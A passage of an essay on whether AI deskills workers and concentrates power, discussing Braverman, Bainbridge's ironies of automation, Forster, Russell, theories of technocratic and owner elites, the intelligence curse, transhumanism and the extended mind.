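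Adler thinks autonomy is the wrong measure of skill because it compares everyone with the lone craftsman. A surgeon in a modern operating theatre has to work with an anaesthetist and several nurses and follow written protocols, and so has less freedom than a village bonesetter but far more skill. This seems right. The fall in discretion is still bad news for those who care about agency, but it is weak evidence about whether people are becoming less able.

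Braverman's critics also accused him of ignoring workers who fight back. Cohen, in *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, calls this the central criticism of the book and names Andrew Friedman and Richard Edwards among the first to make it. Workers resisted Taylor's own system in 1911, when moulders at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out after a time-study specialist timed one of them with a stopwatch. Congress held hearings on Taylor's methods, and from 1915 it refused to pay for stopwatch studies in government arsenals. Friedman added that managers sometimes choose to give workers discretion because people who cooperate do better work. Both points apply only while the employer needs the workers, as the studios needed their screenwriters in 2023.

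### Skills that fade without practice

The argument from practice doesn't depend on anyone wanting cheaper workers. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, begins with an engineer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

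Watching a machine control a process does not maintain the skill needed to take over from it. When experienced operators move a chemical process to a new level, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while beginners overshoot, correct too hard and overshoot again. An operator who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become a beginner again, and may also be unable to tell whether the readings are swinging because of a fault in the plant or because of their own last adjustment. People usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than routine operation requires.

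Operators who stop running a plant by hand lose knowledge as well as manual skill. Bainbridge asks readers to think of a subject they passed an exam in at school and have not thought about since. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for running the plant, because people remember this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas an operator responding to an alarm has to act at once.

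People cannot simply watch more carefully either, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If the company makes them write down the readings, they can do so without noticing what the numbers are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. The company probably bought the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, faster and from more information, yet the company asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

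She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or else train on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to make decisions by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if that was less efficient.

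Automation can be well worth having even if Bainbridge is right in every detail. Suppose operators who run a plant by hand mishandle 10 of every 1,000 tricky episodes. After automation, the machine deals correctly with 990 of the 1,000 and leaves the ten hardest to the operators. Operators in good practice would mishandle one of those ten, but rusty ones mishandle four. The plant is much safer, with four accidents instead of ten, although three of the four happen because the operators have lost their skill. Studies of airline pilots and of doctors who perform colonoscopies have since examined how much skill people actually lose.

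People who supervise AI are in some ways better off than Bainbridge's operators. A lawyer checking a contract drafted by an AI system usually has hours rather than seconds, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem-solvers when they weren't rushed. But the system's errors may be less obvious than a broken pump that sets off an alarm, because a wrong clause can read as smoothly as a correct one. The lawyer can find such a clause only by knowing the law well, and may have learned the law by drafting contracts, which the AI system now does.

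As AI becomes better than people at making decisions, people find it harder to judge those decisions. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, recounts a randomised trial in which doctors who could consult a language model did not significantly outperform doctors with conventional resources, while the model alone did better than both groups. If doctors make the model less accurate, a hospital may reasonably question whether they should check its work. A superintelligence would by definition make better decisions than people in almost every field. Supervisors could still check whether its results seemed acceptable, but they could not work through the decisions themselves.

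### Knowledge that nobody needs to learn

Bainbridge noted in passing that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) imagines what happens after many such generations. People live alone in underground rooms, where a vast Machine brings them food, music, medicine and conversation at the touch of a button. Each attendant knows one small part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. When the music starts to jar and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain to a committee and then get used to it. The equipment that repairs the Machine has broken, and nobody knows how to fix it, so the Machine stops and nearly everyone underground dies.

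In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates that more than 100 billion people have lived, and that together they have spent about a trillion years, or roughly ten years each, learning and teaching what civilisation needs in order to continue. They had to, because the knowledge survived only if each generation taught it to the next. If machines can run everything, that reason for learning and teaching disappears. Russell thinks that once people stop passing on what they know, it will be very hard to start again.

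A smaller version of this has already happened. In the 2000s the US government found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who had made the material in the 1980s had retired or left. It recovered the process after years of delay, but unlike Forster's people, it had plenty of other engineers to work on the problem.

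Russell's argument assumes that people learn mainly because they have to, which is only partly true. Computers have played better chess than any human since the late 1990s, yet chess is more popular than ever. People also learn dead languages and make furniture by hand. If AI gave them more free time, they might learn much more. AI could also be an excellent teacher and keep far better records than the makers of Fogbank did. However, what people learn for pleasure may not be what they would need in an emergency. Many would still learn the violin, but fewer would probably learn sewage treatment. A government could pay a few thousand people to keep such skills alive, much as countries pay soldiers in peacetime. The expense would be small compared with the harm of losing the skills, but the government would have to act while there were still people able to teach them.

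### Was Plato's warning about writing a false alarm?

People who think worries about technology making us less capable are overblown often cite Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC. In it, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of exercising their memories. They will read a great deal without proper teaching and seem wise without being so. Sceptics argue that since writing evidently did not ruin humanity, Thamus's warning looks silly, and so does any similar warning about AI.

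But Thamus was probably right about memory. In the 1930s the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia, many of them unable to read, who could perform epics of thousands of lines. The singers composed as they went, using a huge stock of memorised phrases and scenes, rather than reciting a fixed text. Lord concluded that the art died out as singers began to learn their songs from printed books. Hardly anyone in a literate country can do what those singers did, and few of us have tried to learn a long poem by heart.

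He was wrong to think that people would be less wise for it. Writing let them compare arguments, check long calculations and learn from people they would never meet, and these gains far outweighed the loss. (Philosophers who count a notebook as part of its owner's mind would deny that much was lost.) So the *Phaedrus* is better evidence of a correct prediction about a loss worth accepting than of a false alarm.

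AI's benefits may also outweigh the skills people lose by using it, but the success of writing is only weak evidence of this. A book stores an argument and leaves the reader to follow it, while an AI system can do the reasoning and supply just the answer. Readers became better at thinking partly because writing gave them more to think about, and someone who collects answers may not get this benefit. Books are also hard to take away, and once people own them, no company can change their contents or charge more to open them. A company can withdraw its AI system, which leaves people worse off the more they have relied on it.

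### What the thesis predicts

Braverman's argument predicts changes within an occupation. If he is right and insurers adopt AI, claims handlers should need shorter training, earn less relative to workers in other jobs, and have less say in how they work. To test this, researchers would have to compare the same job before and after adoption, preferably using similar firms that adopted the technology later as a comparison group. More software engineering jobs elsewhere would not count against him. Handlers could also lose discretion and still need as much skill, so a loss of discretion alone would not be evidence of deskilling.

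If Bainbridge is right, experienced workers who have used a tool for months should do worse without it than they did before, and worse than colleagues who never had it. The difference should be largest on rare and difficult cases, and regular practice by hand should shrink it. Beginners who train with the tool should also do worse alone than those who spend the same time training without it, and several experiments on AI and learning have now tested this. Testing people without the tool can still miss a loss of capability if the work itself has changed. Germenis argues that precision medicine, which regroups patients by molecular markers and predicted risks, can leave doctors with their old skills intact but suited to disease categories that are no longer used.

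The decline Forster and Russell describe would take decades, but there should be early signs. Fewer people would train in skills that machines have taken over, and fewer plants and hospitals could run manually for a day. If nobody new is learning to run a waterworks without a computer, the average age of the people who can will rise by nearly a year every year, long before the last of them retires.

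## The case that a small elite will separate from everyone else

People who expect technology to divide society disagree about who will form the elite. Since the early nineteenth century, writers have proposed engineers, managers, whoever controls the machines, people with better genes and, most often today, shareholders. Each group would hold its position by different means, and the same advance in AI could make shareholders more powerful and engineers redundant.

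### Experts and managers

The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon wanted experts to rule. His plan for a parliament gave engineers two-thirds of the seats in the chamber that would propose public works. In 1819 he asked readers to imagine that France had lost its three thousand best scientists, artists, engineers, bankers and craftsmen. He thought the country would need at least a generation to recover. He then imagined that it had instead lost thirty thousand other people, including the king's brother, the ministers and the richest landowners. He thought the French would be sad, but the country would carry on much as before.

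A century later, the American economist Thorstein Veblen made a similar case in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He argued that business owners held back production to keep prices high, while a small number of engineers kept the factories and railways running. Industry would stop if the engineers stopped work, so in principle they could take it over and run it through what Veblen called a "soviet of technicians". But he added that the owners had nothing to worry about "just yet".

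Saint-Simon and Veblen recommended rule by experts. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the political theorist James Burnham said it was already happening. *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?* (Renn) traces the idea to Bruno Rizzi, who wrote in 1939 about the power of the Soviet bureaucracy. Burnham thought that states everywhere would take over industry and hand it to the people who knew how to run it. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) retells his forecast that any surviving capitalists would play golf in Florida while managers made every important decision. Burnham saw the Soviet Union as the first such society, with Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and Roosevelt's America close behind.

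Little of this came true. The managerial superstates never divided up the world, and the United States and the Soviet Union became allies against Germany. By the 1980s, Americans had enthusiastically returned to private property, which Burnham had thought was dying out. Milanović (2025) concludes that the managerial revolution never happened. Burnham was right that managers would make the daily decisions in most large companies, but wrong that they would push the owners aside. Companies began to pay executives largely in shares, which made them owners themselves.

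Another problem, which George Orwell noticed in 1946, is that Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening would continue. He expected Germany to win the war while it was winning. Anyone who forecasts a new ruling class from two years of AI progress risks the same mistake. Burnham's error about managers is more useful because it shows that two groups with different sources of power may merge instead of fighting. An engineer at an AI company who takes part of her pay in shares is already moving from one group to the other.

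Michael Young's *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) is a satire about a Britain that gives the best positions to the cleverest people. Its narrator, a complacent sociologist writing in 2034, explains that schools now find every bright working-class child and train them for the elite. This deprives the working class of the able people who used to lead its unions, and those who fail can no longer blame bad luck. An official committee finds that about a third of adults have nothing to offer the ordinary economy, so many of them become servants. According to a final footnote, the narrator has died in a riot.

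AI could take away these experts' power. If it could do the work of France's three thousand best scientists and engineers, the country might hardly notice losing them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to cut staff from the bottom up. A firm first stops hiring juniors, because AI does their tasks for less, and then lays off each layer above them until only the top executives remain. In a few firms, the board may decide that AI does the executives' jobs better too. Drago and Laine call this last step their most speculative, since people may keep an advantage in taste, local knowledge and long-term planning.

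Renn calls AI the first real challenge to managerial society, but warns that it may do more harm than the system it challenges. Rule by experts poorly describes a world with superintelligence, although it may describe the next year or two quite well. Until AI can replace them, the few thousand people who know how to build the most advanced systems are as indispensable as Veblen's engineers.

### Whoever controls the machines

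Burnham's managers still needed workers. The best-known description of an elite that doesn't is in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to superintelligence, reprinted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named its author only on the following page. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found it there and reprinted it in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000.

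In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He thinks nobody can guess what will follow if people let the machines make all the decisions. If people keep control, an ordinary person may control a car or a home computer, but a tiny elite will control the large systems. Kaczynski grants that this was already true in the 1990s, but the elite would now have better techniques for managing the masses and would no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A more humane one might persuade them to have fewer children until they died out. A soft-hearted one might keep them healthy, supply them with hobbies and treat anyone still dissatisfied as a patient. He thinks people might be happy under such care but would be no freer than domestic animals.

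One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane. Even so, he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage, and he didn't think condemning its author answered it. As an engineer, he knew that complicated systems have effects nobody intends, as when the overuse of antibiotics produced resistant bacteria. He had assumed that truly intelligent machines were a long way off, but Kurzweil and others convinced him that they might arrive within his lifetime.

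Most of Joy's essay is about a different fear, that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let a small group, or even one person, cause destruction that had once required a state. But if governments prevent this by keeping dangerous technology away from individuals, more of it stays with governments and the companies they trust, and Kaczynski's elite has fewer rivals. Joy proposed that everyone give up the most dangerous research, which would address both fears if everyone complied.

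Kaczynski's passage is weakest where it treats the elite as one person with one temperament. Real elites compete, and a losing faction may look for allies among ordinary people. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives gave the vote to many working men in British towns, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. But once machines do the work and the fighting, the masses may have only their votes to offer an ally. Kaczynski's argument is therefore strongest where a single group controls the machines and holds no elections.

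### The genetically enhanced

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the Princeton biologist Lee Silver imagined an elite that is genetically different from everyone else. In his scenario for the year 2350, a tenth of Americans are "GenRich", because their ancestors paid to give their children genes for health, intelligence or talent. They run business, the media and science. Everyone else is a "Natural", and most Naturals do low-paid service work. GenRich parents discourage their children from marrying Naturals, because such marriages would waste generations of investment, and eventually the two castes can no longer have children together. The castes arise without anyone planning them, because each couple buys its children the best start it can afford, as parents do today when they pay for private schools.

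Progress towards Silver's castes has been slow. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all by a tiny amount. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score out of ten would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average, which is within the margin of error of a single test. Gene editing could eventually do much more, and the gains could accumulate if the same families kept buying it. But a human generation takes more than twenty years, and a marriage between a GenRich man and a Natural woman would mix the castes again.

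Silver's elite has the same weakness as Young's, because cleverness pays only while employers need clever people. If AI does all the valuable work by the time the first GenRich children leave school, their genes will not earn them a higher salary. They might still live longer and healthier lives than everyone else, which would be a serious inequality. But their power to rule would have to come from something they owned or controlled, and enhancement would be one of the things such an elite buys.

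### Owners and the intelligence curse

Kaczynski never explained how the elite would come to control the machines, and the simplest answer is that it would own them. Drago and Laine begin by asking why governments and companies look after ordinary people at all. They answer that people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and that they can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. A technology company gives its engineers free meals and does their laundry because they might otherwise leave for a competitor.

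Once AI does the work, companies no longer make money by giving workers free meals and laundry, and governments no longer make money by funding schools. Drago and Laine call this loss of the incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse". They expect it to hit ordinary people first and leave owners and officials in charge, at least for a while, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave no human with much influence.

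Their model is the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people poorly. But their own examples show that the outcome can vary widely. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades took power. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period.

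Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers are generous when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a left-wing rebellion and spent heavily, including on hospitals, to win the population over, while Equatorial Guinea's president faced no comparable movement. If they are right, rulers with an army and police force of obedient machines would have less reason to be generous.

Norway, already a democracy, avoided the resource curse because it had an honest civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept this explanation, but they think few countries could copy Norway. However, most AI profits now arise in rich democracies, which are more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. In these countries, AI could remove the financial reason for looking after people while leaving them the vote. Drago and Laine make a good case that the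 vote would be under strain, but they don't show that it would fail.

Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has begun if rich countries started to depend on taxes from AI companies about as much as oil states depend on oil. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Greater dependence on AI companies would show only that governments have an incentive to neglect people. Other evidence, such as what they spend on schools, would be needed to show whether they act on it.

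Drago and Laine also argue that social mobility would end. They imagine children explaining their family's high position by saying that an uncle once worked at OpenAI. At present, rich people struggle to buy talent. Investors find it hard to recognise brilliant engineers unless they are good engineers themselves, brilliant engineers are rare, and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay. Somebody with little money can therefore still start a company and overtake a rich competitor. AI would remove all three obstacles, because anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of the best engineer. An investment fund could then start hundreds of companies without human founders.

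Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the arithmetic behind an earlier version of Laine's argument. If everyone has equally good AI advice on investment, everyone earns the same rate of return. At 20 per cent a year, someone who began with 100,000 has about 620,000 after ten years, and someone who began with 10 million has about 62 million. The second person still has a hundred times as much as the first, and a person who began with nothing still has nothing. In practice, heirs divide fortunes, owners give them away and governments tax them, which could narrow the gap. But the gap could also widen, because the person with 100,000 probably has to live on part of the return.

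### People rich in both wages and capital

Many rich people today are workers as well as owners. Milanović and Gilman describe a class they call "homoploutic", from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". Its members are in the top tenth by pay, by income from capital and by total income. About 30 per cent of the richest tenth of Americans belong to this class, or 3 per cent of the whole population. In the 1980s the share of the richest tenth was about a fifth, according to Milanović. In Mexico, where most rich people still live off property, the class makes up less than 1 per cent of the population. Milanović says nobody yet knows how many of these Americans inherited their capital and how many saved it from high salaries.

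*La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian edition of Milanović and Gilman's essay, explains why this class is so secure. A family that lives on wages suffers when its members lose their jobs, and a family that lives on investments suffers when markets fall, but a homoploutic family has both incomes and can rely on one if it loses the other. Like the elite Young described, its members also tend to feel that they have earned their position because they studied and worked hard, and they may forget that part of it comes from capital.

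AI threatens this arrangement because it could eliminate salaries while raising income from capital. In 2022 members of the class received on average about $20,500 each from capital, or some $82,000 for a family of four. If the parents were surgeons and lost their salaries, the family would be comfortable but would hardly belong to a ruling class. Higher profits might make up some of the loss. The top 1 per cent by capital income received nearly $100,000 each and would do much better. The elite could therefore become far smaller than the 3 per cent, leaving out many doctors, lawyers and engineers who expect to belong to it.

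The people who now benefit most from high pay and high returns would not lose their political influence overnight if AI took their jobs. A redundant surgeon has good reason to support a tax on AI profits, so this class could come to oppose the owners of AI. How likely this is depends on which jobs AI takes and how quickly. Milanović, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, considers the effects of AI difficult or even impossible to predict now.

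### Does talk of superintelligence give its makers power?

Some critics think that the makers of AI are gaining political power by talking about superintelligence before they have built it. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), accuses the heads of AI companies of presenting themselves as "reluctant guardians" who alone can protect humanity from what they are building. In O'Sullivan's account, this role justifies enormous investment and light regulation. It also makes the end of the world seem more urgent than ordinary complaints, such as those of an Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device dictates every movement. Company leaders tell citizens that the technology is beyond their understanding and that any delay would let someone less responsible build it first. O'Sullivan sees these leaders as claiming authority because they understand a danger, whereas Saint-Simon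 thought experts should rule because they kept the country going.

In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that companies racing to build AI that can do anything a person can are centralising power and harming marginalised groups, while using words such as "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held to account. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Gebru and Torres say inspired the race. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead, because engineers can test whether a system is safe only if they know what it is for.

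A claim can be true even if it benefits the people who make it. O'Sullivan wrote that since the mid-twentieth century forecasters had promised human-level AI within a couple of decades and kept pushing the date back. This was fair as history, but past delays don't show that the latest forecasts are wrong. Not everyone who talks about superintelligence wants its makers to have more power. The tens of thousands who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* want a ban on building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom O'Sullivan names as a founder of this way of thinking, has spent years calling for AI companies to stop. A history of an idea's origins, such as the one Gebru and Torres offer, can't show whether the idea is right.

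These objections don't answer the complaint about power, which applies whether or not superintelligence is near. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the consent of the people it affects. If the danger is real, the lack of consent is worse. Milanović (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, places the companies' founders in a longer trend, in which governments had already moved many decisions from voters to bodies of experts. Milanović thinks the founders would like to go much further and let technology make political decisions in general.

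O'Sullivan's best example of who has power in an AI company is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The non-profit board that controlled the company removed Altman because it doubted his candour. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the board resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that capital won, but Microsoft's offer was so powerful because OpenAI was worth little without its staff. Researchers could still defeat a board in 2023 by threatening to leave, but they could not do so at a company whose AI does the research.

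### Would the owners be safe?

Even shareholders might not remain part of the elite for long. In June 2026 Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, disagreed with people who hope to secure their future by earning a fortune or joining an AI company before it is too late. Borretti assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work better and more cheaply than people. He pictures the resulting society as a pyramid in which machines do the work at the bottom, the state holds the weapons at the top, and a thin layer of shareholders sits between them, doing nothing that either needs.

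The shareholders' claim to profits rests on legal documents that are worth something only while the state enforces them. Today a government that seizes companies frightens off investors and drives away the people who make the companies work. Aligned AI would keep working after a seizure, as bees do after a beekeeper takes their honey. In a major war, the government would want the owners' factories, and the owners would sue. Borretti expects the government to arrest them and take the factories anyway. He thinks officials would be replaced next, because a state whose leaders have to sleep and read briefings will lose to one that leaves decisions to machines.

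History offers examples on both sides. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the richest man in the country, and within a few years a state company owned most of his oil business. But in April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in June. He gave the mills back at once, and the strike that followed lasted more than seven weeks. Borretti could say that the Korean War did not threaten the existence of the United States, but he would still need to explain why the courts would stop mattering. It is only part of an explanation that governments would no longer need the owners' work, because Truman could have kept the mills running without the owners and the court still stopped him.

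Borretti also assumes that the machines would obey the state. If they obeyed the companies that built them, the shareholders' representatives might command more force than the government and so rank above it. Legal ownership would then matter less than whose instructions the machines follow. Borretti allows that people might keep useful roles alongside AI, in which case much of his argument would not apply. If his whole argument is right, no human elite survives, so the criticism about rule by a few people would hold only for a time and the criticism about lost agency would apply to everyone.

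Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the idea of a "permanent underclass" ignores law, democracy and institutions. Shareholders can keep their wealth for generations only if courts and parliaments remain strong enough to protect it, but a parliament that strong can also tax shares and pay the money out to everyone else. A permanent overclass therefore needs institutions that always protect its wealth and never redistribute it.

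Such institutions existed in nineteenth-century Britain, which protected property very well and redistributed little, but for most of the century the majority of men, and all women, could not vote in parliamentary elections. As the electorate grew, so did taxes on the rich. Krier's objection is therefore strong wherever elections still decide policy, and anyone who predicts an underclass has to argue that elections would stop deciding it. Drago and Laine point to *The Great Leveler* (2017), a history of inequality in which Walter Scheidel found that large reductions in inequality had nearly always followed mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague. That is a reason to doubt that voters would reduce inequality peacefully, but it is far from proof, since few of the societies Scheidel studied were democracies with universal suffrage.

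The software writer swyx also accepts that an underclass will exist and that gaps will widen, but rejects the word "permanent" as fatalistic because AI helps people to rise. A programmer who learns to direct AI agents well can now do the work of a large team. This is a good argument while AI needs someone to direct it, and Drago and Laine agree that starting a company has become easier for now. They disagree with swyx about what will happen once investors can use AI without the programmer.

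The choice of remedy also depends on who the elite would be. Milanović considers giving every citizen unsellable shares in the leading AI companies, or nationalising the companies and paying the profits to everyone. Both would spread the income in much the same way, but the shares would leave the companies outside public control, so Kaczynski's elite could remain in place while everyone received a dividend. Nationalisation would give the state control of the machines, which should reassure people who trust their government and alarm anyone who agrees with Borretti about what a state does to people it no longer needs.

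## The case that the same path enlarges and spreads human ability

The people who defend this path hold different views. Transhumanists want people to be free to improve their own bodies and minds. Some philosophers hold that our minds already extend into our tools, so a better tool makes its user more capable. Heads of AI companies promise everyone a good doctor and a good teacher. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. If they are right, many hopes and fears about superintelligence are premature.

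### Enhanced people and who would pay for them

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists as people who think science can improve human nature and who want individuals to choose their own improvements. Enough improvements might make someone "posthuman", with a much longer healthy life or a much greater intellect than anyone has now. Bostrom was partly answering Leon Kass, an American bioethicist who thought that someone who mastered their own nature would end up like a "contented cow". Kass pointed to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens fill their lives with drugs and easy pleasures.

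Bostrom replies that Huxley's citizens are the opposite of enhanced. Their rulers deliberately stunt most of them and train them not to want independence. The novel shows what a government can do with biotechnology when nobody can refuse it, so Bostrom would leave the choice to individuals and parents. This reply works better against the novel than against Kass, since people might freely choose contentment. Bostrom grants that some would debase themselves, but some people already do, and we don't usually take away everyone's right to choose because of it.

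Bostrom distinguishes dignity as the basic respect that everyone can claim from dignity as an excellence of character, which people have to very different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have both. Fukuyama feared that ordinary people would lose their equal status, but Bostrom thinks he was treating respect as if there were only a fixed amount of it. Western societies extended full moral status to women, men without property and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. But in each case a powerful group admitted a weaker one, whereas Fukuyama worried about newcomers who would be more powerful than everyone else and would decide whether to respect the rest.

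Bostrom answers that laws already protect weak people from strong ones. The tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle enslave the shortest 10 per cent, but they don't. Height is an easy case, though, because tall people have few interests in common. Europeans with better ships and guns did enslave Africans for centuries under laws that Europeans wrote.

Habermas worries that designed children would resent their origins, but Bostrom has some evidence against this. In the 1970s, critics wrongly predicted that "test-tube babies" would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned how they were conceived. However, parents didn't choose those children's talents, so the comparison addresses only part of Habermas's worry.

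Pope Leo's encyclical rejects transhumanism as a goal, but critics on the left more often ask who could afford it. The sociologist James Hughes is a transhumanist who shares their concern. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he accepted that a free market in enhancement could divide society and wanted governments to make safe enhancements available to everyone. People who hold this view often call themselves techno-progressives.

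Public access would work better for some enhancements than for others. Suppose rich parents can buy edited embryos fifteen years before the public health service offers them. The other children born in those years would miss out for life, because embryo editing can't be done after birth. With a memory drug, everyone could start to catch up as soon as the service offered it. Hughes's argument also depends on a government willing to pay. If Drago and Laine are right that governments invest in people because they need them to work, a state funded by AI profits would have little reason to pay to improve its citizens' memories.

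### Tools as part of the mind

Few people have a brain implant but most carry a phone, and some philosophers think the difference between the two matters less than it seems. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking can take place partly outside the head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too and goes there from memory. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

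Clark and Chalmers also cite research on the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Pressing a button to turn a shape takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. So players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If they turned the shape with an implant, we would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

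If they are right, the usual test for deskilling, how well people perform unaided, measures the wrong thing. Taking away Otto's notebook and then asking him for the address is like asking Inga when she is too drunk to remember. Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, describe how the philosophers Caroline King and Karina Vold applied this reasoning to students with learning disabilities. King's example is Dana, who can plan her work only with a graphic organiser, a chart for laying out ideas. King thinks it would be unfair to say that Dana can't plan. Hernández-Orallo, in *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, imagines a time when AI has every human skill, and wants schools to judge everyone by what they contribute to teams of humans and machines.

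Cassinadri and Fasoli object that King and Vold's appeal to fairness doesn't show where a mind ends. No experiment can currently show whether a tool is part of someone's thinking or only aids it. They also think King and Vold wrongly assume that a student who relies on a tool deserves less credit unless the tool counts as part of her, and overlook the skill of using a tool well. Dana's school could let her use the organiser and give her full marks without deciding whether it is part of her mind.

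A chatbot is harder to count as part of its user's mind than a notebook is. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear: he nearly always consults the notebook, he can do so easily, he accepts what he finds without question, and he wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it at the time. They were unsure whether the last was necessary. A chatbot's user has often never seen its answer before and has good reason to question it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people who use a language model well are consulting it, and that it is not part of their minds.

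People who use AI badly come closer to having its reasoning count as their own. *AI as IA* (2025) imagines Theodore, who has a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation, so one might count its reasoning as his. By that standard, the reasoning would become less his own if he began to check it, which seems backwards.

Andy Clark has since applied the idea of the extended mind to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in 2025 that AI systems can in principle become part of a person's thinking, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that stop outside help from weakening their minds. To find out whether someone has these habits, we would have to see how well they can judge an answer for themselves, so some unassisted testing is useful even on his view.

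The best reason to keep testing people without their tools is that somebody else controls the tools. Unlike Otto's notebook, a chatbot can change overnight. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because so many users complained about losing it. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* warns that people are extending their minds into devices that companies own, monitor and partly manipulate for their own ends. *Hostile Scaffolding*, by Timms and Spurrett, describes outside support that benefits someone else by exploiting the person who relies on it, as electronic gambling machines do.

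Clark and Chalmers anticipated part of this objection when they wrote that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, but that this possibility doesn't mean she has no beliefs. That is a fair defence of their claim about minds, but a surgeon, unlike a company that supplies an AI system, has no business model that depends on altering her memory. A defender of the claim could also use the objection to demand stronger rights for users. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that if an AI system is part of how someone thinks, restricting it needs a much stronger justification than changing a product does. As long as companies can change or withdraw AI systems as they please, it is worth testing people both with and without them. An employer can find out how much work will get done by testing people with the tool, and anyone who wonders how they would manage if the price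 went up tenfold can find out by trying a week without it.

### Expert help for everyone

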